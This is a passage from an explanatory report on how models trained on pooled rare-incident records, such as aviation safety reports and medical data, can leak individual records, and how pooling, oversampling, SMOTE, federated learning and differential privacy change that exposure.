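The pool's managers could test for this by planting invented names in otherwise realistic reports and calculating the exposure of the name alone. Carlini and colleagues advise matching the planted secrets to the risk being tested, with very unusual secrets for the worst case and more typical ones for the average case. The managers would also need to consider the number of candidates, which limits the maximum exposure. With 10,000 possible names, the maximum is only about 13, compared with 30 for a nine-digit number, but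 a score of 13 would still mean that the technician's name is the most probable candidate.

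## How exposed are incident records like those used to teach rare-event handling?

Exposure depends first on whether the records are already public. A model trained on published incident reports can reveal little beyond what the reports contain, so the greater danger is that a reader works out which event a report describes even though it omits names. For private records, the closest measurements come from medicine. Attacks on medical models can identify a few patients almost perfectly while doing little better than guessing overall, and a language model trained on unredacted hospital records reproduced names from them. Rare patients are often, but not always, among the most exposed.

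### Two aviation pools

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) resembles the pool of plant incidents. NASA has run it since 1976, with funding from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report incidents that they think compromised safety. The FAA offers them limited immunity from penalties if they report within ten days and meet other conditions. NASA is not allowed to give the FAA anything that could identify the people involved.

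Each record in the database contains the reporter's narrative and codes added by NASA's analysts. NASA (2017) says it removes the names of people and companies and any other identifying information. According to General Aviation News (2019), analysts usually delete airport identifiers, describe most small aircraft only as "high-wing" or "low-wing", and destroy the original reports. Anyone can read the edited records, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* allows downloads of up to 10,000 at a time. NASA (2021) lists airlines, manufacturers, researchers and the media among the users.

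The FAA's *Business Rules* state that less than 20% of reports enter the database. NASA also excludes accidents and crimes. It forwards accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* specifies that these reports keep their identifying details.

The other pool is the NTSB's investigation reports, which contain a narrative and standard categories such as aircraft damage (destroyed, substantial, minor or none). *Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that the public can read the reports freely and uses the damage categories as labels for training classifiers.

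Researchers have trained language models on both pools. *SafeAeroBERT* (Andrade and Walsh, 2023) adapted BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to the jargon of aviation safety reports. According to *NASP-T* (2025), SafeAeroBERT was trained on over 400,000 reports from the two pools, and a similar model, *Aviation-BERT*, on more than 500,000. Such models help sort new reports by type of problem.

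A type of incident that appears only once in a voluntary reporting system may still be common. The FAA warns against using data from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to estimate how often incidents happen, because many people who could report one don't. A model still has only one record to learn from, but learning it is more useful if the incident is common.

### Tracing a nameless report

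Even after the names are removed from a report, people who were there can recognize the incident, and so can anyone who has read about it in the news.

*Example: the pool's managers publish the plastic-sheet account without the site, the date or the technician's name. A local newspaper has reported that a plastic sheet stopped a cooling pump at a nearby plant. Only one account in the pool fits, so a reader now knows which plant it describes and can read what the staff did wrong. If the story had been about a valve leak, thousands of accounts would have fitted.*

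This kind of matching needs no access to a model, and it works best on the rarest incidents. Free text makes it easier because identifying details can be anywhere. Software can blank out a field labelled "site", but it may leave in a remark about the tide that narrows the search to a few coastal plants. ASRS avoids some of the risk by leaving out accidents, which attract the most news coverage, but a near-collision that passengers noticed could still reach the newspapers.

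A successful match could also reduce the number of future reports. NASA says its independence from employers and regulators keeps reports coming in to ASRS and a similar system for railways, because it assures people of confidentiality and protection from punishment.

Membership inference is of little use against a public pool of incident reports, because anyone can look up whether a report is in it. For private data, membership alone can be sensitive, as in NIST's example of a rare-disease study. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, describe the same risk for a model trained only on patients with cancer. A private pool that accepts only serious failures would pose the same risk, because every operator with a record in it has had a serious failure.

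News coverage may also give an attacker part of a private record. Knolle and colleagues tested how much a partial record helps, using a model that predicted hospital admission from 64 facts about each emergency patient. They gave the attacker only 20 of these facts, including age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack became less successful overall, but some patients remained highly exposed. An attacker would probably find it harder to reconstruct a written account well enough for the attack to work.

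### Near-certain identification of a few patients

Knolle and colleagues measured exposure for each patient in seven collections of clinical data, which ranged from about 16,500 skin photographs to 418,000 emergency department records. They trained 200 models on each collection, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each model's confidence on a record with and without that patient in its training data. As in LiRA, they assumed that both sets of confidence values follow a bell curve. The attack's AUC for a single record is then:

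record AUC = Φ((average with − average without) / √(variance with + variance without))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

*Example: in the earlier LiRA example, the two averages differed by 0.5 for the routine pump failure and by 5 for the outlier, with all variances equal to 1. The record AUCs are 0.64 and 0.9998.*

In every collection, the attack was close to perfect for a small number of patients, while its AUC over all records stayed near 0.5. Larger models left many more patients exposed in this way. On the skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or more for no images with the smallest model, one in 10,000 with a larger one, one in 1,000 with a still larger one, and one in ten with the best-performing model, which had first learned from over 14 million ordinary photographs. Knolle and colleagues used the same training settings for all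 the models, so better tuning of the large ones might have reduced the difference.

Better performance doesn't always require this much exposure. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on the output of existing image models, leaving the image models' parameters unchanged. The classifiers were trained to detect conditions in chest X-rays from 10,500 patients, and each again used half of them. The table shows one set of runs with an image model called RAD-DINO.

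| Classifier | AUC for detecting conditions in new patients | Attack AUC over all records | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Neural network, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.9% |
| Neural network, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 59.3% |

The additional 25 passes exposed most of the patients and didn't improve the diagnoses. RAD-DINO had already been trained on the same collection of X-rays, so Askari and Golnari treat its results as an upper limit for image models suited to the task. With a different image model, only 2.9% of patients reached 0.9 after 30 passes.

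Both studies count a patient as exposed if any of their images is. This makes sense because an attacker needs only one success, but it also gives patients with many images higher scores by chance. When Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, so that there was nothing to detect, 1% of patients still scored about 0.61 or higher. The number of images per patient explained 19% to 33% of the variation in exposure. When they averaged over each patient's images instead, the number of images explained at most 4% in most of their tests.

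### Rare patients or unusual pictures?

Knolle and colleagues also found that small groups were often over-represented among the 1% of records with the highest AUCs. In a collection of breast X-rays, most of them from healthy women, images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the riskiest 1% as in the whole collection. Images of extremely dense breasts were between eight and nine times as common. The suspicious images were over-represented even though the models had learned only to estimate breast density, from training labels that didn't mention tumours.

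Among the emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were 2.3 times as common in the riskiest 1% as overall. Black patients were 1.3 times as common, and patients with cancer 1.2 times.

Even when these ratios are high, most of a group's records can fall outside the top 1%. A group that is 13 times as common in the top 1% as overall has about 13% of its records there. For patients with cancer, the share is about 1.2%, compared with the 1% expected without over-representation. Across all the comparisons, the link between a group's size and its over-representation was weak to moderate.

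Askari and Golnari found that the most exposed patients tended to have unusual findings or few similar patients in the data, which is close to what Feldman's theory means by a rare subpopulation. But these features were weak predictors. Having few similar patients explained at most 6.4% of the variation in exposure beyond what other features explained. All the features together explained 7% to 30% when the researchers scored patients without taking the maximum over their images.

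They also tested whether a patient is easier to identify when the image model's output clearly reveals the patient's sex, age or race, and found almost no difference. The attack was as successful as before when they removed most of the demographic information that a simple classifier could read. Knolle and colleagues' findings about small groups can still hold, because how clearly a model can recognize a group is different from how many members the group has.

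Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*. They fine-tuned several medical image models and compared the loss on selected images when each was included in the training data and when it was left out. They found memorization in every combination of model and dataset, but the rarest class was not the most memorized. Appearance also mattered. Turning images grey in a dataset whose classes were equally common raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480, but the same change in two classes of similar rarity raised memorization in one and lowered it in the other.

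If incident records behave the same way, the most exposed record in the pool might be a routine valve leak that one operator filed on an old form. The managers could not find it by counting the incidents of each kind.

### How much do health models recite?

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) found little sign of recitation in their model, EHRMamba2. It was trained on hospital records consisting of sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests, with no written notes. Given the start of a patient's record, it generates a possible continuation.

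One test measured whether the model would reveal a stigmatized diagnosis. The researchers removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, sampled many continuations for each patient, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis. The table shows what share of the patients with each type of diagnosis were flagged.

| Type of diagnosis | Prompt: age only | First 10 codes | First 50 codes |
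|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 0% | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 0% | 0.4% | 11.4% |

Even these figures overstate memorization, since a model can infer a diagnosis as a doctor would. For one flagged patient, the model predicted HIV from a prompt that included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and such low counts are common in people with HIV. In a more suspicious case, the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old, though the prompt revealed little except a history of falls. To distinguish memory from inference, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction persisted. In the two cases they describe in detail, the model made the same prediction for patients of similar age, which suggests it had learned a general pattern. The test isn't conclusive, though, because age can legitimately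 affect a diagnosis.

They also looked for leaks about patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that occurs only once in the training data. They gave the model the patient's age and the rare code, then checked whether it produced a sensitive diagnosis. Two codes raised concern, one for dependence on sedatives and one for a mild manic episode. But each code already implies the type of diagnosis the test was looking for, so the model didn't need to have memorized the patient's record. Unprompted, the model produced rare codes less often than they occur in the data, and its closest reconstructions of real records consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests. Both observations fit the earlier evidence that rare text is hard to extract.

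A membership attack on 10,000 samples found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training set. This result is less reassuring than it seems because the attack used no reference models, and the researchers compared the two groups as a whole, which could hide a few highly exposed patients like those Knolle and colleagues found.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which simple probes failed to extract patients' identifiers from a BERT model trained on clinical notes, though stronger attacks might succeed. That model is the medical model most similar to SafeAeroBERT, since both are versions of BERT trained on specialist narratives.

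Models that write text can reveal much more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to diagnose patients using 10,000 hospital records that still contained identifying details. Its first-choice diagnosis was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%. When the researchers gave it the beginnings of the training records, its 10,000 responses reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

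The researchers checked each item against the patient's record, but a match doesn't prove memorization, because a model can guess an age and some names may belong to doctors who sign many reports. These counts group the items by type of identifier, so they don't show whether patients with rare conditions were more exposed.

Longer prompts made recitation much more common. Given 50 tokens of a record, the fine-tuned model reproduced 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3% of cases, compared with none for the original model. With 500 tokens, the figures were 28.2% and 7.2%. The original model's 7.2% rate shows that some of the apparent recitation comes from standard phrases that a model can predict without having seen the records.

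Li and colleagues also read 200 responses that overlapped noticeably with the originals and found 30 identifiers that their automatic detection tool had missed, although 23 were only the patient's sex. Another 98 items, including histories of substance use, family relationships and treatment details, fell outside the usual definition of protected information. A tool that deletes names and dates would leave most of these in place, and such details could connect a nameless record to a news story.

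Stopping training early helped only partly. In a medical version of Llama 3, recitation had already risen substantially after three or four passes over the data, while its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth passes, the share of responses with a recited run of 30 tokens rose from 7.5% to 11.6%, and the diagnoses got worse.

### From patients to incidents

None of these medical studies attacked a model trained on incident reports, so their numbers don't carry over directly. Hospital notes are full of dates and signatures, while an incident report may name nobody. NASA also deletes names from ASRS reports before publishing them, so a model trained on the published reports can't reproduce those names. Multiplying Li and colleagues' count by five would give about 16,000 reproduced identifiers for a pool of 50,000 accounts, but that assumes the accounts contain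 as many identifiers as hospital notes do.

The uneven exposure of individual records is more likely to carry over to incident records. It appeared in all seven of Knolle and colleagues' collections, including heart recordings and tables of emergency data, and earlier in ordinary photographs. The pool's managers should therefore expect it too. They can also reasonably infer that a language model fine-tuned on unredacted accounts might output names from them. The medical evidence does not justify assuming that the rarest kinds of incident will be the most exposed, since Parampottupadam and colleagues found the opposite for one measure and the other studies found only modest links.

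Operators also differ from patients in that the twenty operators contribute an average of 2,500 records each, whereas most patients contribute only a few. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) reports that attacks revealed more when they averaged the evidence over all of a patient's records. Someone with many of an operator's reports could use the same method to find out whether the operator contributes to the pool. If the list of participants is public, that attack reveals nothing new, and the remaining secret is whether a particular incident is in the pool.

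## Do pooling and oversampling raise or lower the exposure?

Pooling lowers the exposure of a rare record if other operators have filed similar ones, but it has little effect for the rarest kinds of incident. Oversampling usually raises exposure because it shows the model the same few records repeatedly, and repetition makes text easier to extract.

### How many rare records gain company?

*Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) attributes the exposure of minority records to the small number of similar records in the data. Pooling can add similar records. Suppose that, in a pool of 20 operators, incidents of a given kind occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, producing an average of λ records per operator. The number of records from each operator then follows a Poisson distribution. If one operator has a single record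 of this kind, it stays unique in the pool only if the other 19 operators have none, which has probability exp(−19λ).

| Average records per operator | Average records in the pool | Chance that an operator's only record stays unique | Average effect on the model, compared with a unique record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 2% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 39% | 65% |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 91% | 95% |

The last column uses the approximation by Suleymanov and colleagues, in which a record's effect is inversely proportional to the size of its group. The approximation is rough for groups this small. Blocked intakes, at one incident in 50,000, are in the middle row, so there was a 61% chance that the data would include another blocked intake besides the plastic-sheet record, but it didn't.

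By the same calculation, if incidents follow the Zipf pattern, about 1,060 of each operator's 2,500 records are the only ones of their kind in that operator's data, or about 21,000 across all twenty operators. After pooling, about 60% of these have at least one other record of the same kind in the data. The remaining 40%, about 8,500 records, are still unique and are mostly of the rarest kinds.

Real operators differ from one another, which can change these numbers a lot. If only one of them uses a certain type of pump, pooling adds no similar examples of failures peculiar to that pump. Names and other details also stay unique, even when the incident is a common one.

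Pooling also gives more people access to the model. Each operator can now query a model trained on the other nineteen's records, and has 2,500 records from similar plants for training reference models. If nineteen operators shared their data, they would know every record in the pool except the twentieth's.

### Bigger datasets and longer training

A bigger pool can lower a record's exposure even if the record stays unique. In experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, language models memorized less of each student essay, job application or medical case as the training set grew. Each record received a smaller share of the updates, and the models had more shared patterns to learn.

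But the same researchers found a case in which mixing rare records with common ones exposed the rare ones more. They trained models on 2,000 artificial job-applicant files. Most of the training questions asked for contact details in the file, but a few asked for the applicant's favourite number, which was random and was not in the file. When the favourite-number questions made up 1% of the data, the models memorized the numbers far more strongly than when they trained on the same 20 examples alone. At 5% to 10%, mixing made little difference.

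The explanation is that training on the mixture ran longer. Developers commonly stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Training on the favourite-number examples alone reached that point after one pass, since there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the common examples kept lowering the held-out loss for several more passes, and the model memorized more of the random numbers on each pass.

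If all twenty operators have the same mix of incidents, pooling doesn't change the share of rare ones, so it shouldn't cause this effect. The risk is greater for an operator that adds only a few unusual records to a large pool of familiar failures. Names in routine reports are vulnerable in the same way, because a model can keep memorizing them while its predictions about pumps and valves improve.

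In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested pooling on language models that flag harmful messages or users in distress. They combined three datasets: single prompts, longer conversations, and collections of conversations from the same user. Pooling made membership inference slightly less successful with LoRA but gave no protection with full fine-tuning, where the AUC on the most vulnerable records approached 0.80 in several cases. Because the datasets were so different, pooling probably added similar examples for only a few records, which makes this a weak test of what would happen if similar operators pooled similar incidents.

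### Repeating the rare records

*Loss weighting* is an alternative to oversampling that shows the model each record once per pass but multiplies the record's loss. With plain gradient descent, a weight of 20 has about the same effect over one pass as 20 copies. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) points out that both methods rely on the few rare examples that developers have. The model trains more on those examples but gets no new information about how such incidents vary. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) notes that oversampling tends to make models overfit the rare classes.

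*Example: the pool's managers show every singleton 20 times per pass and train for three passes. The model sees the plastic-sheet account 60 times and a routine account three times.*

If the loss covers the full account, the technician's name also gets 60 repetitions. Weighting only the loss on the response would avoid this.

Hughes and colleagues also tested oversampling directly by doubling and quadrupling the training data, either with exact copies or with paraphrases by another language model. They then attacked borderline texts, those to which a separately trained classifier gave the lowest probability of the correct label.

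| Extra training data | Change in AUC on borderline texts |
|---|---|
| Exact copies, twice the data | +0.11 |
| Exact copies, four times the data | +0.14 |
| Paraphrases, twice the data | −0.08 |
| Paraphrases, four times the data | −0.10 |

With exact copies, the AUC reached 0.955 in the worst case. On texts that weren't borderline, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.59 with either copies or paraphrases, so the copies mainly exposed records that were already vulnerable. Borderline texts aren't necessarily rare, and the researchers found no significant evidence that their content was unusual. The experiment also doesn't show what happens to singletons. The paraphrases lowered the AUC and improved the classifier's accuracy, so they look like a better way to oversample.

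Making several passes over a small fine-tuning set also repeats every record in it. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter language model on the same total amount of text in two ways, one pass over a full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620 and two passes over half of it gave 0.744. Some of that increase may come from the smaller dataset. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that memorization kept rising after the held-out loss had reached its minimum, and levelled off only after about ten times as many passes. A team that trains for longer to get the last few rare incidents right may therefore expose all the other records.

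### Does weighting always raise exposure?

Weighting has a less predictable effect. Suleymanov and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. It slightly reduced the success of membership inference against decision trees and neural networks. Balancing the data with artificial records had similarly small and inconsistent effects, and sometimes made membership inference more successful.

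Their derivation suggests why. Giving every record in a group a weight w multiplies each record's pull on the model's parameters by w, but it strengthens the pull of the other records in the group by the same factor. If some parameters matter only for that group, the two effects cancel and each record's influence stays at about one over the group's size. This result applies to a smooth model that has finished training, and is less reassuring for a neural network that would have stopped before fitting the rare records without the extra weight.

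Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, found a clear increase in exposure when they forced neural networks to have nearly equal error rates across groups. Their artificial dataset had the same design as the one Suleymanov and colleagues later used, with about 50 records in the smallest group. For that group, the constraint raised training accuracy from 50.1% to 78.8% and the attack's accuracy from 61.8% to 69.2%. The attack's accuracy on the other groups changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The risk for one record rose from 0.63 to 0.93, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

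Tuning the attack on its own test records probably inflated both percentages, but it doesn't explain the increase. Suleymanov and colleagues later found that a similar constraint reduced exposure in random forests but worked poorly for neural networks. The effect seems to depend on whether the extra pressure makes a model learn what the group's members share or fit each one separately, and a singleton has no other members for the model to learn from.

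### Artificial records between real ones

SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, avoids exact copies by creating new records between existing ones. It picks a record from a rare class and one of that record's nearest neighbours in the class, usually from the closest five. The new record is at a random point on the line between them:

new record = record + u × (neighbour − record), with u random between 0 and 1

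*Example: two blocked-intake records list flows of 40 and 20 litres per second and pump temperatures of 60 and 90 degrees. With u = 0.5, SMOTE creates a record with a flow of 30 and a temperature of 75.*

SMOTE is designed for numbers such as sensor readings, so it can't be applied directly to written accounts. It also needs at least two records in a class. If the managers treat each kind of incident as a class, SMOTE can't create new examples for a kind that has only one record. If they use the ten responses as classes, it may blend two unrelated incidents that happen to need the same response.

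In *SMOTE and Mirrors*, Ganev, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tested how much SMOTE leaks about the real records, using eight public datasets of 336 to 11,183 records. They first attacked neural networks, targeting up to 100 rare records per dataset. The attacks' average AUC was 0.58 when the networks had trained only on real data and 0.68 when SMOTE had added artificial records. In the dataset where common records outnumbered rare ones by 130 to 1, the AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80. In the least imbalanced dataset, at 8.6 to 1, it stayed at 0.50. SMOTE creates more artificial records from each real one when the imbalance is greater.

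Publishing the artificial records is much riskier. Membership inference on them had an average AUC of 0.93, and the researchers could also reconstruct the real records. Three or more artificial records in a straight line reveal a line between two real ones, and a real record lies wherever at least three such lines meet. This method recovered an average of 85% of the rare records with no false reconstructions, and it recovered every rare record in the four datasets with an imbalance above 20 to 1. The attacker needed only one artificial dataset and the knowledge that SMOTE had produced it.

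A common privacy check trains a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones. In these tests, almost none of the records it labelled as real were real, so the check missed the danger completely. The pool's managers could easily run such a check and wrongly conclude that their artificial records were safe to share. Differentially private training isn't an easy fix either. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (2024) shows that applying SMOTE first makes the privacy guarantee much weaker.

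### Several reports of one incident

Two shift supervisors and a contractor might each report the same stalled pump, or an operator might file a draft and then a corrected version. Software that removes exact duplicates would keep all of these reports, although much of their wording is the same. The model trains on several records, but they all reveal the same incident, so the pooling calculation shouldn't count them as separate incidents.

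Near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies, according to a figure that *Merlin* (2026) cites from *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024). *The Mosaic Memory* also searched a large public text collection and found that near-copies outnumbered exact copies for about a tenth of the duplicated passages. Near-copies that deduplication missed may also explain why Carlini and colleagues found, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, that removing duplicates reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies but not of those with more.

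For membership inference, the effect of near-copies depends on what the model learns to predict. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first tested image classifiers. Adding eight slightly altered versions of a vulnerable image to the training data lowered the attack's AUC for the original from about 0.78 to 0.56, because the other versions made the original redundant. Adding similar images with a conflicting label instead raised the AUC by about 0.12. So if one supervisor files the stalled pump under "shut down" and the other under "switch to the backup supply", each report may make the other easier to identify as training data.

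In language models, the exact text remained detectable. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles, many of which exist in several versions. An attack detected whether other versions of an article were in the training data with an AUC of 0.98. When they were, it detected whether the exact article was there too with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.87 when there were no other versions. The researchers also trained a small model to classify texts and, separately, to predict the words of those same texts, using paraphrases as the other versions. The AUC for the exact text was 0.53 with classification and 1.00 with word prediction.

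An attacker who doesn't know that the training data contains other versions of an article will often wrongly conclude that the article itself was used. The researchers set their attack to wrongly flag 1% of unused articles with no other versions in the training data. It then flagged 99.7% of unused articles that had other versions there. Removing the closest versions and retraining barely helped. With the attack set to a 5% error rate, the remaining versions still caused errors for 92% to 99% of the articles they resembled. Paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the original caused errors in only 10% of cases.

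Even if the attack flags the journalist's leaked draft, the operator may have filed a different version, or a contractor may have reported the incident instead. But the journalist probably wants to know whether the pump stalled, and any version in the pool is evidence of that. The same problem applies to the paraphrases that looked promising in the oversampling test. Hughes and colleagues measured whether an attacker could detect the original text, not whether an attacker could detect the incident in any wording.

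### Leaving the records with their owners

The operators could avoid handing over their reports by using *federated learning*. Each operator trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changed parameters to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the twenty copies and sends the result back for the next round. This protects the reports from theft at a central store and from the other operators' staff, but the finished model has still learned from all 50,000 records. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that sharing parameters instead of data doesn't help against memorization, because the parameters contain the memorized values.

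Attacking a federated model can also take little computation. *Res-MIA* (2026) describes an attack on federated image models that needs no reference models. The attack removes fine detail from an image in steps and measures how much the model's confidence drops, which differs between training images and other images. With five steps, it took 18.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary query, so checking 50,000 images would take about 16 minutes.

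The coordinator may learn even more than someone who has only the finished model. It receives each operator's parameters before averaging, so a change caused by the plastic-sheet record is mixed with the effects of 2,500 records instead of 50,000. It also knows which operator sent those parameters.

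## Why does differential privacy cost accuracy on rare events?

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can change a model. This has little effect on accuracy for routine pump failures, since the model can learn the same response from thousands of records. But the plastic-sheet record is the only one about a blocked intake, so limiting its effect also limits what the model can learn about blocked intakes.

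### The definition

Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't. In the version that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use, a randomized training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every such pair satisfies

Pr[outcome when trained with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[same outcome when trained without it] + δ

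and the same inequality with the two training sets swapped. An outcome can be any property of the trained model, such as recommending a shutdown when an intake is blocked. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. They can differ by a factor of about 1.1 when epsilon is 0.1, 2.7 when it is 1, and 3,000 when it is 8. Delta (δ) allows a small probability that this limit fails. Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below one over the number of records, which is 0.00002 for the pool.

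Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if an attacker knows every other record, but it is weaker than some advertising suggests. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database. The definition only limits how much that person's record can change the result.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Ordinary training computes a *gradient* for each record in a batch, which is the change to the parameters that would raise the record's loss fastest. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, the standard private method, changes this in four ways:

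1. It picks each batch at random. Every record enters independently with probability q, the *sampling rate*. If q is 0.02, a batch contains about 1,000 of the pool's 50,000 records.
2. It clips each record's gradient, which means shortening any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C without changing its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the *noise multiplier*. Dividing the result by the expected batch size gives the update.
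4. It counts the privacy spent. Each step reveals a little more about the records, and a procedure called a privacy accountant converts the total into an epsilon for the whole training run.

Clipping is necessary because gradients have no natural maximum length. Without a limit, one extreme record could shift the parameters too far for any fixed amount of noise to hide. Clipping tends to shorten the gradients of rare records the most, because the longest gradients tend to come from records the model still gets badly wrong.

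*Example: halfway through training, a routine pump failure has a gradient of length 0.5 and the plastic-sheet record one of length 10. With C = 1, the first stays at 0.5 and the second shrinks to 1. The plastic-sheet record had 20 times the pull of the routine one and now has twice as much.*

### How much can a model learn from one record?

Suppose the managers use a sampling rate of 0.02 and a noise multiplier of 1, and train for 1,000 steps. Each record then appears in about 20 batches. Consider one fixed direction in which the parameters would have to move for the model to learn about blocked intakes. The plastic-sheet record can push them by at most C each time it appears, while the noise pushes them randomly at every step. Random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps T:

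signal = q × T × C = 20C

noise = σ × C × √T = 31.6C

signal / noise = q × √T / σ = 0.63

The signal reaches 0.63 only if every clipped gradient has the maximum length allowed by clipping and they all point in the same direction. Records whose gradients point in the same direction add to the signal without adding to the noise.

| Similar records in the pool | Signal relative to the noise | Chance that the total push is in the right direction |
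|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 97% |
| 10 | 6.3 | almost 100% |

With no record of a blocked intake, the chance would be 50%. One record is too few to make the noise almost irrelevant, but ten are enough. A real network is more complicated because its gradients change direction as it learns. Later batches can also correct noise that makes the model worse on pump failures in general. But if the noise harms only the response to blocked intakes, no other record will correct it.

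An attacker faces the same noise. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the privacy of a long DP-SGD run by comparing two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with averages μ apart. Working out whether a record was in the training set is at least as hard as telling from a single reading which of the two curves it came from. For many steps, the distance is approximately

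μ = q × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

This gives 0.83 for the pool. That is somewhat higher than 0.63 because the guarantee also covers an attacker who watches every step, and a record stands out more in the few steps that include it. The two figures are nearly equal when the noise multiplier is large.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a distance of 0.83 lets the best possible attack identify a training record only 1.2% of the time. For the outliers in the earlier LiRA example, the distance was 5, which lets the attack identify them 97% of the time. Private training would have made these outliers very hard to identify, but it does this by making the model behave much as it would have without each record.

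An attacker could therefore detect anything a model can learn from one record alone. If the plastic-sheet record reliably changed the model's response to blocked intakes from "shut down" to "switch to the backup supply", anyone could ask the model about a blocked intake and infer from its answer that the record was in the pool. The noise can't hide the operator's incident without also keeping the model from learning from it. This conflict doesn't arise if the model could have learned the same response from other pump failures or from public text.

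### Turning the noise into an epsilon

With delta at 0.00001, a distance of 0.83 corresponds to an epsilon of about 3.5. The managers shouldn't publish that figure as their guarantee, because it comes from an approximation. The 2026 paper *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* uses a similar approximation only to help readers interpret its results. It sets the noise with a numerical method that certifies an upper bound.

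The accounting method can make a large difference to the calculated epsilon. For the same training run, with a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculated an epsilon of 1.26 with their own method and 9.34 with an older one, because their proof was better. For a private classifier of handwritten digits, Bu and colleagues calculated an epsilon of 5.07 with their approximation and 7.10 with the method of Abadi and colleagues.

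The managers could help the model learn from singletons by training for longer. With 4,000 steps instead of 1,000, the signal doubles to 1.26 times the noise, but epsilon rises to about 8. Changing the batch size would not avoid this tradeoff, because larger batches would include the plastic-sheet record more often but need correspondingly more noise. *Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that, as the number of steps grows, the noise multiplier needed for a given guarantee becomes proportional to the sampling rate. A bigger pool would help only if it contained more blocked intakes.

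Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, shows the effect at a much larger scale. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start, using an epsilon of 2 per 1,024-token sequence. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma* that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally provide facts that appeared in many. The technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 trillion tokens of data and 100,000 training steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. Each sequence was therefore in about four batches, and by the calculation used for the pool, its signal was at most about 2% of the noise.

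### Feldman's limit on fitting a label

Feldman proved a limit that applies to every private training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It concerns a label that the rest of the data doesn't reveal:

Pr[model gives the record's label] ≤ e^ε × (chance that the best guess is right) + δ

Suppose the managers train ten versions of the model, each with a different one of the ten responses as the label on the plastic-sheet record. If the label had no effect, the model's answer would match it in one version out of ten on average. Differential privacy lets the label multiply the chance of any answer by at most e^ε, plus delta, so the average chance of a match is at most e^ε × 10%, plus delta.

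Under the theorem, this limit also implies a minimum loss of accuracy, because each singleton the model doesn't fit adds a known amount of error (τ₁ in Feldman's main inequality). The last column of the table gives this minimum for the pool, assuming its incidents follow the Zipf pattern.

| Epsilon | Highest chance of fitting a singleton | Lowest possible added error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 6.7 percentage points |
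| 1 | 27% | 5.8 points |
| 2 | 74% | 2.1 points |
| 2.3 or more | 100% | 0 |

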